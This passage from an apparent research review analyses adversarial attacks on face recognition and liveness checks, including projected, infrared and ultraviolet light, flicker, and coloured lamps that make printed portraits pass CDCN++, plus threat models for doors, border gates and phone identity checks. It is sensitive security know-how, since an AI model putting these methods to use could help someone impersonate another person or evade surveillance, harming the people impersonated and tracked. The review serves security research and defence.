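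| Impersonate one of three celebrities | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 | not tested |
| Impersonate the five most similar people in a database | 44 of 50 | 39 of 50 | not tested |
| Dodge | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

These are the best figures for impersonation by light on live people, and the commercial result is the most relevant to real systems. With 25 attempts, a rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 79%. The scoring was also generous, because an attempt succeeded if any single image from about 30 seconds of recording passed the threshold. A door that allows three tries would give the attacker far fewer chances. Nguyen and colleagues state no separate rule for dodging. One unrecognised image would mean little there, because a surveillance system needs only one good image to find someone.

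Some attempts failed because strong light in the room washed out the projection, or because the pattern covered so much of the face that the detector couldn't detect a face at all. Others failed because of extreme poses or poor focus. The method also assumes that the camera's response to two lights together equals the sum of its responses to each, which isn't true when a bright patch reaches the maximum pixel value or the camera changes its exposure.

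*ProjAttacker*, by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), tries to model these effects before projecting anything. It optimises the pattern as a texture on a three-dimensional face and simulates how skin reflects light and how the camera processes the image. According to the *Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025), at each wavelength the simulation combines the projector's light, natural light, the share of light that skin reflects and a standard observer's colour sensitivity. A neural network trained on 2,270 image pairs from a camera simulator then imitates adjustments such as contrast, colour correction and noise removal.

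This should narrow the gap between simulated and real light, but the simulation uses a reflectance curve for Asian skin and the spectrum of sunlight. The predicted colours would be less accurate on other skin or under indoor lamps. Liu and colleagues report that digital and physical tests support the method, and that alignment errors were negligible in 50 physical tests. They consider it practical for attacking door access systems and phone unlocking. Borsukiewicz and colleagues disagree because the method relies on dedicated equipment and controlled lighting.

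### Infrared light

Digital cameras often respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see. A small infrared source near the face can therefore produce a pale purple spot in the image without bystanders noticing. Zhou and colleagues used this effect for both dodging and impersonation in *Invisible Mask*.

The infrared dodging attack stops the system before it reaches the matcher. Enough infrared on the face made facial landmark detection fail in every frame of a five-second video of one person, so the system had no aligned face to turn into an embedding.

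For impersonation, the software searches for the position, size and brightness of each spot that bring the attacker's embedding closest to the victim's. With five spots and an overall strength, it sets 21 numbers. This gives much less control than a projector, so the attack worked best for people who already resembled each other. Zhou and colleagues simulated three attackers against photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. The table groups the victims by their original similarity to the attacker, with the published distances converted to cosines. The threshold is 0.38.

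| Original similarity | Simulated success, range over three attackers |
|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.38 | 73% to 76% |
| 0.23 to 0.30 | 47% to 48% |
| 0.15 to 0.23 | 14% to 19% |

The spots raised the cosine by only about 0.11 on average. That would often be enough for an attacker chosen for resembling the victim, but two strangers with a cosine near 0 would remain far below the threshold. Nguyen and colleagues' projector, by contrast, did no better against the most similar people in a database than against a fixed celebrity, presumably because it gave the attacker more control than either target required.

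Zhou and colleagues report that one experimenter also tried the attack physically, on four victims drawn from those closest to him, and could reproduce the calculated images well enough to fool FaceNet. He had up to ten minutes per victim to adjust the light, while a display showed his current distance to the victim's embedding. Such a display requires a copy of the matcher, and a real door would not provide one. After the main calibration, one case still did not meet the threshold for a match, and final adjustments by hand sometimes gave a better match than the calculated image.

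Health risks kept the physical tests small. Zhou and colleagues estimated that the light on the skin was about 50% stronger than sunlight, and the experimenter rested for five minutes after each minute of exposure. The attack needs a camera that records infrared as if it were visible light. All the phones and laptops they checked in 2018 did this, but a camera with a good infrared filter wouldn't. Some systems also use a separate near-infrared camera for protection.

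An infrared attack can also target the camera instead of the face. Wei and colleagues describe Agile, which shines an invisible laser into the camera's sensor and can block recognition altogether, or cause dodging or impersonation. Another camera would not record the laser light on the person's skin.

### Ultraviolet light and flicker

UVHat applies the same idea with ultraviolet light instead of infrared. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Angle Assault*, place ultraviolet emitters on a hat and simulate how their light would appear on a curved head. They choose the emitter settings by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. This needs no gradients from the target, so the attack works in the black-box setting, whereas the infrared attack assumed an exact copy of the matcher. They report that UVHat succeeds substantially more often than earlier attacks and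 has an effect from several viewing angles.

Ultraviolet attacks are likely to face tighter physical limits than infrared ones. Ordinary lenses and sensor filters absorb much of the ultraviolet light, and cameras will vary in how much of the rest they record. Stronger emitters would compensate, but ultraviolet can injure the eyes and skin of the wearer and people nearby.

Flickering LEDs exploit a camera's timing rather than the range of wavelengths it detects. Many cameras read an image row by row. If a lamp flickers too fast for people to notice, the room looks steadily lit, but some rows collect more light than others and the image has bright and dark bands. The bands cross the eyes, nose and mouth, so the detector may find no face, or the matcher may receive an aligned face with false edges. Dodging is the natural goal because impersonation would be much harder. The attacker can shape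 the bands in only one direction across the image and can't easily choose where they fall on a moving face.

Flicker produces fainter bands when the exposure is long enough to average many flashes, or when steady light from a window or another lamp dominates. A camera that exposes all its rows at once records no bands, though successive images may differ in brightness.

### A live person under false light

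Light attacks have an advantage over masks when a system also checks that the face is live. Liu and colleagues note that masks often fail this check because they cover the face, whereas a projector leaves the skin exposed. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that checks designed for prints and masks would be inadequate against projected light, but left testing this to later work. Someone who uses a lamp to avoid recognition or impersonate another person is live, so the error is in the matcher, whereas coloured light on a printed portrait causes an error in the liveness check.

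## How can coloured light make a printed photo pass as a live face?

Colour can reveal that a face is printed. A printer mixes its colours from a few inks and can't reproduce every shade of skin, and the camera then distorts those colours again. *Towards Data-Centric Face Anti-Spoofing* (2024) imitates the printer's colour changes to make training images for liveness checks. It converts face images using one of seven published ink profiles, then back to RGB, leaving the colours changed. If a liveness check relies on such colour differences, an attacker may be able to mislead it by changing the colours again.

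In *Colour Processing in Adversarial Attacks on Face Liveness Systems*, Abduh and Ivrissimtzis (2019) tested the effect of colour saturation. They trained ResNet, a general-purpose image network, to separate live faces from pictures of faces, then raised the saturation of the pictures. The network performed worse as saturation rose. They also printed some of the altered pictures or displayed them on screens, and the network's loss, a measure of its error, also rose with saturation. This second test used few images, and a higher loss doesn't always change the network's decision.

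In AdvColor, the attack by Cao and colleagues, the attacker holds a printed portrait of the victim in front of the camera under a coloured lamp. The attack succeeds if the liveness check accepts the print as a live face and the matcher still recognises the victim.

### Three numbers on a grey portrait

Before using a lamp, the attacker can search for a suitable colour in software. AdvColor replaces each pixel by its luma Y and multiplies that by a separate factor for each channel:

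(R, G, B) → (*s*<sub>R</sub>Y, *s*<sub>G</sub>Y, *s*<sub>B</sub>Y)

The same three factors apply to the whole image, so the attacker chooses only three numbers. If all three equal 1, the result is a greyscale picture. Otherwise, every pixel has the same tint and only the brightness varies.

Even the greyscale step can change colour values by more than the usual noise limit of 8 levels. Skin with the RGB values (200, 150, 120) has a luma of about 162, so its blue value rises by 42 levels before any tint is added.

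The pattern of light and dark survives. The luma of the tinted pixel is

(0.3*s*<sub>R</sub> + 0.59*s*<sub>G</sub> + 0.11*s*<sub>B</sub>) · Y

and the bracket has the same value at every pixel. Matchers can therefore usually still recognise the person, provided no channel is clipped and the picture doesn't become too dark.

A coloured lamp has a similar effect on a real print because it changes how much red, green and blue light the paper reflects towards the camera. The filter would closely approximate this effect on a greyscale print. On a colour print, the inks reflect different shares of the lamp's light, so some of the original colour differences remain.

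### Why the liveness check can fail

The main target was CDCN++, a liveness network from *Searching Central Difference Convolutional Networks for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2020). An ordinary convolution adds up the pixel values around a point, each multiplied by a learned weight. CDCN++ combines this with a second sum, which uses the difference between each neighbour and the central pixel:

*y* = (1 − θ) Σ *w*<sub>n</sub> *x*<sub>n</sub> + θ Σ *w*<sub>n</sub> (*x*<sub>n</sub> − *x*<sub>0</sub>)

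Here *x*<sub>0</sub> is the central value, *x*<sub>n</sub> are the values around it, *w*<sub>n</sub> are the weights, and θ sets the balance between the two sums. The first sum responds to intensity, and the second to fine local changes such as the texture of paper.

Coloured light affects both sums. A coloured lamp multiplies pixel values, which changes the differences between neighbouring pixels that the second sum depends on. Adding the same amount to every pixel would leave those differences unchanged. For example, if two neighbouring pixels have red values of 100 and 110 and the lamp halves the red light, they become 50 and 55, and their difference shrinks from 10 to 5. A tint therefore changes the strength of the texture signal in each channel as well as the colour.

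A tint can move the network's output towards "live" most likely because the network was trained on too few suitable images. Public liveness collections are small compared with the millions of photographs used to train matchers. *Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) lists 55 people in one widely used collection and 165 in another, though a third, CelebA-Spoof, has 10,000. If a network has seen few faces or prints under strongly coloured light, its output for them may be close to arbitrary. The attacker then only has to find a colour under which the network happens to classify the print as "live".

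### Searching with only a yes or no

AdvColor works in the hard-label case. It finds colours by particle swarm optimisation, a method that tests a group of candidates and moves them towards the best ones found so far. Each candidate is a set of three factors, *s*. In the standard form of the method, every round updates it by

*v* ← *wv* + *r*<sub>1</sub>(*p* − *s*) + *r*<sub>2</sub>(*g* − *s*), then *s* ← *s* + *v*

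The step *v* keeps a fraction *w* of the previous step. It also pulls the candidate towards *p*, the best colour that this candidate has reached, and *g*, the best that any candidate has reached. The random numbers *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> vary the strength of each pull. The method needs no gradients, but it needs a way to rank colours.

If every colour so far has failed, yes-or-no decisions give no reason to prefer one to another, and the search amounts to guessing.

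A colour that fools the network once on a computer may also fail in front of a camera, where exposure, noise and white balance vary. Cao and colleagues therefore average the objective over simulated camera conditions and add a term for image quality. In outline, the search maximises

average over *t* of [ live(*t*(*x*<sub>s</sub>)) + λ · Q(*t*(*x*<sub>s</sub>)) ]

where *x*<sub>s</sub> is the tinted portrait and *t* is one simulated condition. The function "live" is 1 if the check accepts the image and 0 if it doesn't, Q is the quality score, and λ is its weight.

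Averaging makes the search easier to guide, because a colour that passes under 30 of 50 simulated conditions is clearly better than one that passes under 10. The quality term penalises colours that fool the liveness check but make the picture so poor that the system rejects it at the next step.

### Fewer queries than noise, until the camera is simulated

Cao and colleagues ran the software version on 200 images from Replay-Attack, a liveness dataset published in 2012. The simplest form of AdvColor, without simulated camera conditions, needed an average of 34 queries to fool CDCN++. The best competing method, a noise attack called RayS, needed 189.

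The rival attacks were given a norm budget as large as the change AdvColor makes, so that they could be compared with it. *RayS* (2020) describes an attack that looks for the direction in which the smallest change to the image crosses the model's decision boundary. The attack succeeds if that change is within the budget. A larger budget lets more directions qualify, so it should reduce the number of queries RayS needs. The comparison therefore favours RayS on query count, but whether it is fair overall depends on what it is meant to measure.

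But RayS was built for the harder task of finding a barely visible change. It measures the distance to the boundary by binary search, halving the remaining range with each query. That precision is mostly wasted when a change of almost any size is allowed. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) points out that this search uses extra queries and describes a newer attack, ADBA, that compares two directions without measuring either distance exactly. An attack such as ADBA might therefore need fewer than 189 queries.

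Even at the same norm, noise may be less usable than AdvColor's colour change, because it could hide the features that the matcher needs and would be hard to reproduce with a printer and a lamp. The comparison shows that searching over three colour factors takes fewer queries than searching over individual pixels, but it doesn't show how much the swarm contributes. If about 3% of all colours fooled the network, picking colours at random would also take 34 tries on average. Running RayS on the same three factors, or drawing the factors at random, would test the search method better.

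AdvColor loses its advantage in queries when it has to find a colour that works under varied conditions. With simulated camera conditions, it needed 24,315 queries on average, about 700 times as many as without them. Much of the increase comes from testing each colour many times and averaging the results. If the search used 50 conditions per colour, 24,315 queries would test only about 490 colours. At one attempt per second, the search would take almost seven hours, and few real systems would allow so many failed attempts. In practice, the attacker would have to run the search on a copy of the liveness check or on a different model.

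### Prints under a real lamp

In the physical test, CDCN++ accepted 7% of the plain prints as live, compared with 96% under the most effective coloured light. Cao and colleagues report an overall success rate of 88% against the whole chain, which also included a quality score and an open-source matcher.

Choosing the best light afterwards can't explain the difference between 7% and 96%. If colour had no effect, the best of several lights might score slightly above 7% by chance, but nowhere near 96%. However, an attacker who has to pick a colour in advance could have a success rate lower than 96%.

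The overall figure is harder to interpret because the definition of overall success is ambiguous. If it means that the same photograph passed every stage, then about 92% of the photographs that passed the liveness check also passed the other two stages (88/96). On that reading, the liveness check was the main obstacle for plain prints, since at most 7% of them could have succeeded overall. The coloured light got most prints past that check without causing many rejections at later stages.

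The lamp worked much better here than in the relighting experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where real light had only about 30% of the simulated effect on the matcher. AdvColor's task is physically simpler. A print is flat, so the attacker doesn't have to reproduce a pattern of shading on a nose and cheeks. The attacker needs only one tint over the whole picture, and simulating that tint with three factors leaves out less than simulating light on a head.

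The test was still easier than attacking a working terminal. Cao and colleagues photographed the prints and fed the photographs to the model by computer. A phone app or door camera may control when the picture is taken, use several frames, or reject a badly positioned face. The 96% therefore measures how CDCN++ classifies photographs of prints under coloured light, and a complete product could stop many of those photographs from reaching the network.

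### One colour for many portraits

Cao and colleagues also studied universal colours and found that an attacker could reuse a single colour across many portraits, without a new search for each victim. The 24,315 queries therefore matter less, because the attacker could make them once and in private.

The same colours can be reused on different faces, probably because AdvColor's filter contains no information about where the eyes or mouth are. If CDCN++ responds wrongly to a certain tint, it may do so for most faces. Noise, by contrast, is fitted to the pixels of a particular image, so the same pattern may do little on another face.

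Reusing a colour on another model is less reliable. When Cao and colleagues tried this on AENet, a second liveness network, with images from CelebA-Spoof, the success rate was 31.6%. How much of that is due to the colour depends on how many of the attack images AENet would accept without the tint.

The weak transfer suggests that the effective colours exploit something particular to CDCN++ or its training images, rather than a property that all liveness checks use to recognise paper. Adversarial relighting transferred much better between matchers, probably because shadows hide parts of the face that every matcher needs. A tint leaves those parts visible, so a second network can still classify the photo correctly.

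### Two commercial systems

Cao and colleagues also tested two companies' systems with 500 photographs in randomly chosen colours. One system accepted 10.6% of them and the other 3.2%, far below the 96% for CDCN++.

Part of the difference comes from checks on framing and lighting, which are separate from print detection. Commercial systems usually require the face to be a suitable size and in a suitable position, and they may reject a picture that is too dark or unevenly lit. These checks are mainly there to help ordinary users take usable pictures, but they also make an attack harder. If the print is too far away, its edges may show or the face may be too small. A strong tint can darken the image enough to fail a lighting check. In either case, the system rejects the attempt before its liveness network has classified the print.

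The rejections are therefore weak evidence about the liveness networks. A network might have accepted many of the rejected photographs if they had been better framed. An attacker can learn from these failures and correct the framing without knowing anything about the network, especially if the system displays a message such as "move closer".

The colours were also random, so the two rates are not a worst case. An optimised colour worked on almost every print against CDCN++, and a search against the commercial systems might have found more effective colours than the average random one. An attacker also needs only one attempt to work. If each attempt had an independent 10.6% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed about 29% of the time. At 3.2%, the figure would be about 9%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a print that fails once for poor framing may fail again for the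 same reason, but repeated attempts still help the attacker.

The results for these two systems may also overstate the effect of colour, because Cao and colleagues don't report how often either system accepted plain prints. If one already accepted 10% of them, random colours would have added almost nothing. CDCN++ accepted only 7% of plain prints, so there the light clearly caused the increase.

### Evidence from newer liveness checks

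Cao and colleagues released their paper as a preprint in July 2024. No peer-reviewed version or independent replication appears to have followed. Their strongest results come from one liveness network published in 2020, a 2012 image collection and an open-source matcher. The 31.6% on AENet is a reason not to apply the 96% to other networks, let alone to commercial products trained on private data.

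Other work supports the broader claim that an attacker can fool a liveness check without hiding the victim's identity. *AdvGen* (2023) alters the printed picture instead of the light. It generates images designed to fool liveness checks even after being printed or shown on a screen, and reports that they did so while the matcher still recognised the person. In the 2026 slides *Robustness of AI-Based Face Presentation Attack Detection in Identity Proofing*, Zakariyya says that existing liveness methods are not robust to digital adversarial threats. Neither result shows how a current check would respond to a coloured lamp.

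Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested three liveness models in 2026 with a different optical trick. They used a sheet of glass to reflect a second face into the camera's view, so it recorded a mixture of the two faces. When the attack was at full strength, the models accepted between 79.5% and 94.5% of the frames as live.

The reflection didn't cause those figures. Fitzsimmons and Czajka used photographs on a laptop screen instead of live people to make the test easier to reproduce. A good liveness check should reject these screen images, but the three models accepted 89.75% to 95% of them even without any reflection. Adding the reflection made two of the models stricter and left the third almost unchanged. An attacker facing such models wouldn't need coloured light, because an ordinary picture on a screen would usually work.

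There is better evidence on how commercial checks respond to lighting, but it concerns real users. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial liveness checks on selfies that 634 volunteers took in September 2024 (*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*). In office light, seven of the nine rejected less than 3% of live people on every phone tested, but in low light only one did. Low light roughly quadrupled the odds of a wrong rejection. With one of the phones, one product rejected almost nobody in office light but 66% of people in low light.

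Commercial liveness checks are sensitive to the amount of light, and in these tests poor light made them reject more live people. AdvColor instead needs light that makes them accept a print. A check that becomes stricter in unusual light would inconvenience users but be harder to attack with a lamp. Howard and colleagues tested neither prints nor strongly coloured light, so their results don't show whether these products would become stricter under a coloured lamp or fail as CDCN++ did.

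## How does the threat to a deployed system change?

The table compares norm-bounded noise, digital colour filters, relighting and coloured light on a print as threats to a deployed system, but it leaves out projectors.

| Attack | Component misled | Goal | Access needed | Point of entry | Queries to the target | Visibility | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded noise | Mainly the matcher | Dodging or impersonation | The model, a substitute model or many queries | File | None by transfer; thousands with yes-or-no answers | Low | Strong for files, weaker through a camera |
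| Digital colour filter | Matcher | Mainly dodging | The model, a substitute model or yes-or-no answers | File | None by transfer; up to 1,000 in a random search | Often noticeable | Good for object classifiers, scarce for matchers |
| Relighting of a live face | Matcher | Dodging | A matcher similar to the target | Scene | None by transfer | Can look like ordinary light | Good in software; one volunteer under a real lamp |
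| Coloured light on a print | Liveness check | Acceptance of a print as the live victim | Yes-or-no answers or a reusable colour | Scene | 34 in the simplest software test; 24,315 with simulated camera conditions | Obvious | Strong for one network, weak for commercial systems |

### An unattended door

At an unattended door, the camera sends its picture straight to the software, so an attacker cannot apply a digital colour filter without first breaking into the system. But the attacker controls the scene in front of the camera and can use a printed portrait and a lamp without that access. Passers-by or someone reviewing the recordings might notice the odd light, but nobody checks the picture before the door opens.

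An attacker can't easily run a long search at a door, so they would have to arrive with a colour that already works. Cao and colleagues tested three reusable colours on the models they had used to find them. The best colour got 87% of the photographs through the whole chain, and the worst got 52%. When the camera viewed the print at an angle, the rates fell to 42% and 24%. The best colour transferred poorly to a different liveness network, and the second-best fooled that network on only 10.5% of images.

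Cao and colleagues also describe an attacker who leaves a coloured lamp running near the system. The attacker would then not have to set it up each time, but the lamp would also shine on everyone else who uses the door. If the system then started to reject employees, their complaints could expose the attack.

Relighting a live face is less useful against a system that controls a door, because it helps an attacker avoid being recognised (dodging), and such a system normally keeps out anyone it does not recognise.

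### A staffed border gate

At a border gate, the authority installs the camera and the lamps, so the traveller controls neither the image file nor the scene. An officer can also see the traveller and the light on the traveller's face, so holding a printed portrait under a coloured bulb would attract attention at once. Infrared spots on the face would be harder to catch, since the officer could see them only on a screen showing the camera's picture.

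A traveller gains little by avoiding a match with their passport photograph if a failed match sends them to an officer. If the gate also searches a watch list, someone on that list could benefit from avoiding a match there.

The stored photograph may be an easier target. Where applicants supply their own passport picture, they control the file until they submit it. An official then examines the picture, and image quality rules restrict its colour and lighting, so a strong tint would probably be rejected, but faint noise might pass. This is one of the few settings where an attacker has a practical reason to stay within a norm bound, although printing and scanning the picture could destroy the noise.

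### Identity checks by phone

People who verify their identity with a phone are usually alone, so an attacker at home can arrange the room, the lamps and whatever is in front of the camera without anyone watching. The provider's staff might notice a strange tint if they review the recording. To alter the live video digitally, the attacker would have to inject the altered version between the camera and the software.

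Some services also let users upload the picture that the system compares with the live face. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) exploited this on a dating app. Their method generates a synthetic face that a matcher identifies as a particular person, although people see someone different. They made such faces from their own selfies, uploaded them as profile pictures and then took the app's live face check. The app gave the accounts verification badges, even though the people on camera differed from those in the profile pictures in obvious ways, such as gender.

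The person taking the check was live, so a liveness check had nothing to detect. The matcher made the error, and the attacker needed only the upload function to control one of the two images.

Kim and colleagues also tested Amazon's commercial face comparison service. They submitted one batch of 100 images, used the similarity scores the service returned and reached a success rate of over 93% at the default threshold. Because they chose all 100 images in advance, they avoided the long series of adjusted queries that a provider can watch for. The same upload function would accept a filtered photograph, but a synthetic face gives the attacker far more freedom than a colour filter, so the 93% doesn't indicate how well a filter would work.

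### Photographs scraped from the web

A person who posts a photograph controls the file until it is online. A search service can then copy it, process it and compare it with other pictures. The service has no live person to check, so only an attack on the matcher is relevant. Whoever alters the picture may be trying to protect their privacy from the service.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of such protective uses, accordingly call the person who alters the picture the "protector" and the operator of the unwanted system the "adversary". The protector needs a version *x̃* of the photograph *x* that meets two conditions:

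d(*x*, *x̃*) ≤ ε and F(*g*(*x̃*)) ≠ *y*

Here d measures the change in the picture, *g* is any processing after the picture goes online, F is the search system and *y* is the identity it searches for. The first condition keeps the picture worth sharing. For a colour filter, d could measure how unnatural the picture looks instead of how far its pixel values move.

The second condition is harder to meet because the protector must choose *x̃* before knowing *g* or F. The service can restore the image or switch to another matcher years later, and the protector can't revise copies the service has already collected. Older photos and those posted by friends may also remain unprotected.

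Friends will see the altered picture, but they may accept a tint as an ordinary photo filter. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* argues that natural-looking edits such as digital makeup resist simple noise removal, because the visible appearance itself misleads the matcher. That argument should extend to colour filters. The survey also warns that a service could switch matchers or learn to detect and remove a known protective pattern. Some researchers have tested privacy filters on live commercial services, but the survey finds little evidence outside controlled benchmarks. Most tests also assume an opponent who makes little or no effort to undo the protection.

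### What image processing does to noise

A search service has to find and crop a face before it can compare it. Croft and colleagues measured how much this step weakens norm-bounded noise. They used 3,000 photographs of 300 people and three dodging attacks with budgets of 8 or 12 levels. They added the noise only to the stored photographs, not the search photographs, much as in a scraped collection. The attacker had the exact ArcFace matcher but could be wrong about which of seven face detectors the system used.

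The attacks succeeded almost every time with the right detector but less often with the wrong one, and the largest drop was from 100% to 22%. The table gives results for LowKey, an attack intended to protect photographs on social media.

| Detector assumed by the attacker | Detector in the system | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | MTCNN | 100 |
| MTCNN | RetinaFace | 99 |
| MTCNN | OpenCV | 66 |
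| OpenCV | Centerface | 92 |
| Centerface | OpenCV | 22 |

The 78-point fall is the worst case. LowKey still succeeded at least 90% of the time in 23 of the 42 mismatched pairs. Its success rate generally fell little when the detectors cropped faces in similar ways.

The attack's success also depended on the threshold. When the attacker assumed Centerface, the average similarity between the search photograph and its altered copy was 0.71 with OpenCV and 0.72 with another detector, Dlib. Yet the attack succeeded 22% of the time with OpenCV and 80% with Dlib. Croft and colleagues set a separate threshold for each system, at a false accept rate of 5%, which probably explains most of this gap. That rate is very lenient. A stricter system would have a higher threshold, so the same noise would make it miss more genuine matches.

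The noise can even weaken its own attack by changing how the detector crops the face. When Croft and colleagues ran the same detector again on the altered pictures, the crop shifted slightly, and the similarity that LowKey had lowered to −0.58 rose to −0.30. This happened even though the attacker had assumed the right detector and matcher.

How the image was shrunk to the matcher's input size usually made little difference. An attacker can prepare for an unknown detector by optimising the noise over several detectors and resizing methods at once. This raised LowKey's success against OpenCV from 66% to 90%. An unusual detector therefore gives a service only limited protection against noise.

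### Do smooth colour changes survive better?

Colour filters are likely to survive cropping, because a filter changes a pixel's colour in the same way wherever the pixel lies. Filtering and then cropping gives the same result as cropping and then filtering, so an attacker doesn't have to know where the crop will fall.

Shrinking the image also preserves the effect of a filter that scales the colour channels. If shrinking averages two neighbouring green values of 150 and 100, the result is 125. If the filter first multiplies them by 0.7, they become 105 and 70, and their average is 87.5, which is 0.7 times 125. The effect of a colour curve is preserved only approximately, but the difference is small where neighbouring pixels have similar colours. JPEG compression usually stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, which blurs fine colour noise but hardly affects a broad tint.

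Colour correction is a greater danger to these attacks. Automatic white balance is designed to remove an overall tint. If a lamp or filter has reduced every green value by 30%, dividing the green channel by 0.7 restores it almost exactly. Wei and colleagues list white balance among the steps that a physical change must survive, along with lens distortion, sensor noise and compression. White balance is a more immediate problem for a coloured lamp than for a filtered file, because the camera corrects the image before anyone edits the file. A side light is harder to correct, since no single factor per channel can brighten one cheek and darken the other.

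Cao and colleagues provide some direct evidence, though it concerns the liveness check. They randomly changed the brightness, position, rotation, crop and blur of images that had fooled CDCN++. A colour chosen without regard to these changes still worked 49% of the time, compared with 47% for the best noise attack, which had an enlarged budget. So smoothness alone gave the colour filter hardly any advantage.

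The colour filter became more robust than the noise attacks once the attacker optimised for the random changes. It survived 87% of them, while none of the noise attacks produced an image that worked. An attacker can feasibly average over many conditions when searching three numbers, but not when searching thousands of pixels without gradients. Croft and colleagues had gradients and could make their noise more robust.

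Their study left out unrestricted attacks, including lighting attacks, because they considered the loss of image quality too great. It therefore can't show whether a colour filter would mislead a matcher more reliably than noise would when the detector changes.

### How researchers now score attacks

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with two tasks: detecting altered images, and building a matcher that still recognised people correctly. The organisers generated the attacks on an ArcFace model that wasn't among the entries, so every attack relied on transfer.

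The detection task used two error rates and two overall measures. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks the detector passes as clean. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of clean images it flags as attacks. The winning detector had an APCER of 0.19% and a BPCER of 3.47%. Another entry labelled every image clean, so its BPCER was 0% and its APCER was 100%.

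These names come from liveness testing, but the competition applied them to edited files. A low APCER in the challenge doesn't show that a system would reject a printed photograph.

For matchers, the organisers calculated

robustness = (1 − EER) × (1 − ASR)

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally common. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that work. The winning matcher had an EER of 25.9%, compared with 4.1% without attacks, and an ASR of 30.8%. The product (1 − EER) × (1 − ASR) is 0.741 × 0.692, or about 0.51. Operators of a deployed system can't choose its threshold after seeing the attacks, so its actual mix of errors could be worse than at the EER threshold.

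The winning team blurred each image before passing it to a FaceNet matcher. The table shows how often attacks on that system succeeded.

| Attack | Change to the image | Dodging (%) | Impersonation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-FGSM | Noise optimised at several scales | 14.0 | 6.1 |
| PI-FGSM | Noise in local patches | 40.6 | 19.8 |
| Grid occlusion | Black lines over the face | 71.1 | not tested |
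| Most significant bit | Large changes to pixel values | 81.8 | not tested |

Tremoço and colleagues credit the blur with weakening the noise, but the competition doesn't isolate the blur's effect, because the team that used it also had by far the most accurate matcher on clean images. A team that used a restoration network instead did better against the local noise in the dodging test. The two cruder attacks succeeded much more often against the winning system than the noise did, although neither used gradients.

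Blur may not fail against colour filters as it did against black lines. A broad tint survives blurring, but it doesn't hide parts of the face as the lines do. None of the 13 attacks used for training or testing was a colour filter or a change of lighting, so a high robustness score is not evidence of robustness to either.

### A survey of industry opinion

Cao and colleagues argue that visible attacks are a greater practical threat than invisible ones, and support this with a survey. They report using Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to recruit 40 adults who worked in industry. Of these, 78% judged unrestricted attacks more harmful than norm-bounded attacks, and 98% judged them easier to carry out.

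The sample may have been 50 people, because the published breakdowns by age, employer and job each add up to 50. The figures of 78% and 98% also give whole numbers of people out of 50 (39 and 49) but not out of 40. Even with 50 people drawn at random, the 78% would be compatible with a true share of about 65% to 87%.

The participants were mostly algorithm or testing engineers, not a random sample of security staff. Their fields included autonomous driving and healthcare as well as face recognition, and all of them described themselves as at least partly familiar with adversarial attacks.

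The design may also have favoured AdvColor. Participants saw examples, a description and the reported performance of each type of attack, including AdvColor, the researchers' own. The performance figures came from papers on different tasks, so a higher figure didn't mean a more dangerous attack. When participants later rated the attacks, AdvColor came first for how little expertise it required, how easy it was to learn and how easy it was to carry out. These ratings don't measure success against a commercial product.

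The 98% result is still plausible, since switching on a lamp takes less skill than optimising noise. The 78% result is more doubtful because harm depends on the setting. A visible tint wouldn't hinder an attacker at an unattended door but could ruin a passport application. Participants did give one useful reason for their view, which is that companies already protect the data links an attacker would have to use to insert an altered file. More than half of the participants, including all the managers, also warned against underestimating norm-bounded attacks.

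### What the standards test

ISO/IEC 30107-3 (2023) sets out how to test liveness checks and report the results. The British Standards Institution's catalogue lists the second edition, from January 2023, as current. The standard also classifies known types of attack, but it doesn't prescribe any particular liveness method or assess the security of a whole system.

ISO/IEC limit the standard to attacks that take place at the capture device during presentation. A print under a coloured lamp is within that scope, but a scraped photograph with a digital filter and an image injected behind the camera are not. CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification, covers whether software can recognise that injected images and video didn't come from the camera, whatever their colours. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for online authentication, certifies biometric products after laboratory tests that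 include presentation attacks.

A certificate under any of these schemes is evidence about coloured light only if the laboratory varied the light. The public summary of ISO/IEC 30107-3 doesn't mention varying the light. Even if the laboratory did so, a buyer who sees only a combined error rate can't tell whether one colour defeats the check almost every time. CDCN++, for example, accepted 7% of plain prints and 96% of prints under the most effective coloured light. If 95 of every 100 test prints were under ordinary light and 5 were under that colour, the combined error rate would be about 11%.

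Evidence of real incidents is second-hand. Half of the participants in Cao and colleagues' survey said that customers had already reported problems. The paper's main text describes these as problems with perceptible attacks, but its appendix refers to adversarial attacks in general. The paper doesn't identify any customer, product or date, and perceptible attacks would include patches and stickers as well as coloured light, so these answers don't establish that anyone has used a colour or lighting attack to get past a real system. The dating app accepted false profiles in a test by researchers, who used synthetic faces and no special lighting.

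## Which defences work against colour and lighting changes?

Adversarial training is the most popular defence for face verification, according to Kilany and Mahfouz. It implements the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues. For each batch of images, an attack searches the allowed set S for changes that make the network fail, and the training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error on the altered images. Kilany and Mahfouz note that the search slows training and that the resulting networks remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

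If S contains only noise of up to 8 levels, the network never trains on a face whose green values have fallen by 45. It may learn to smooth out fine noise across neighbouring pixels, but smoothing leaves a broad tint unchanged.

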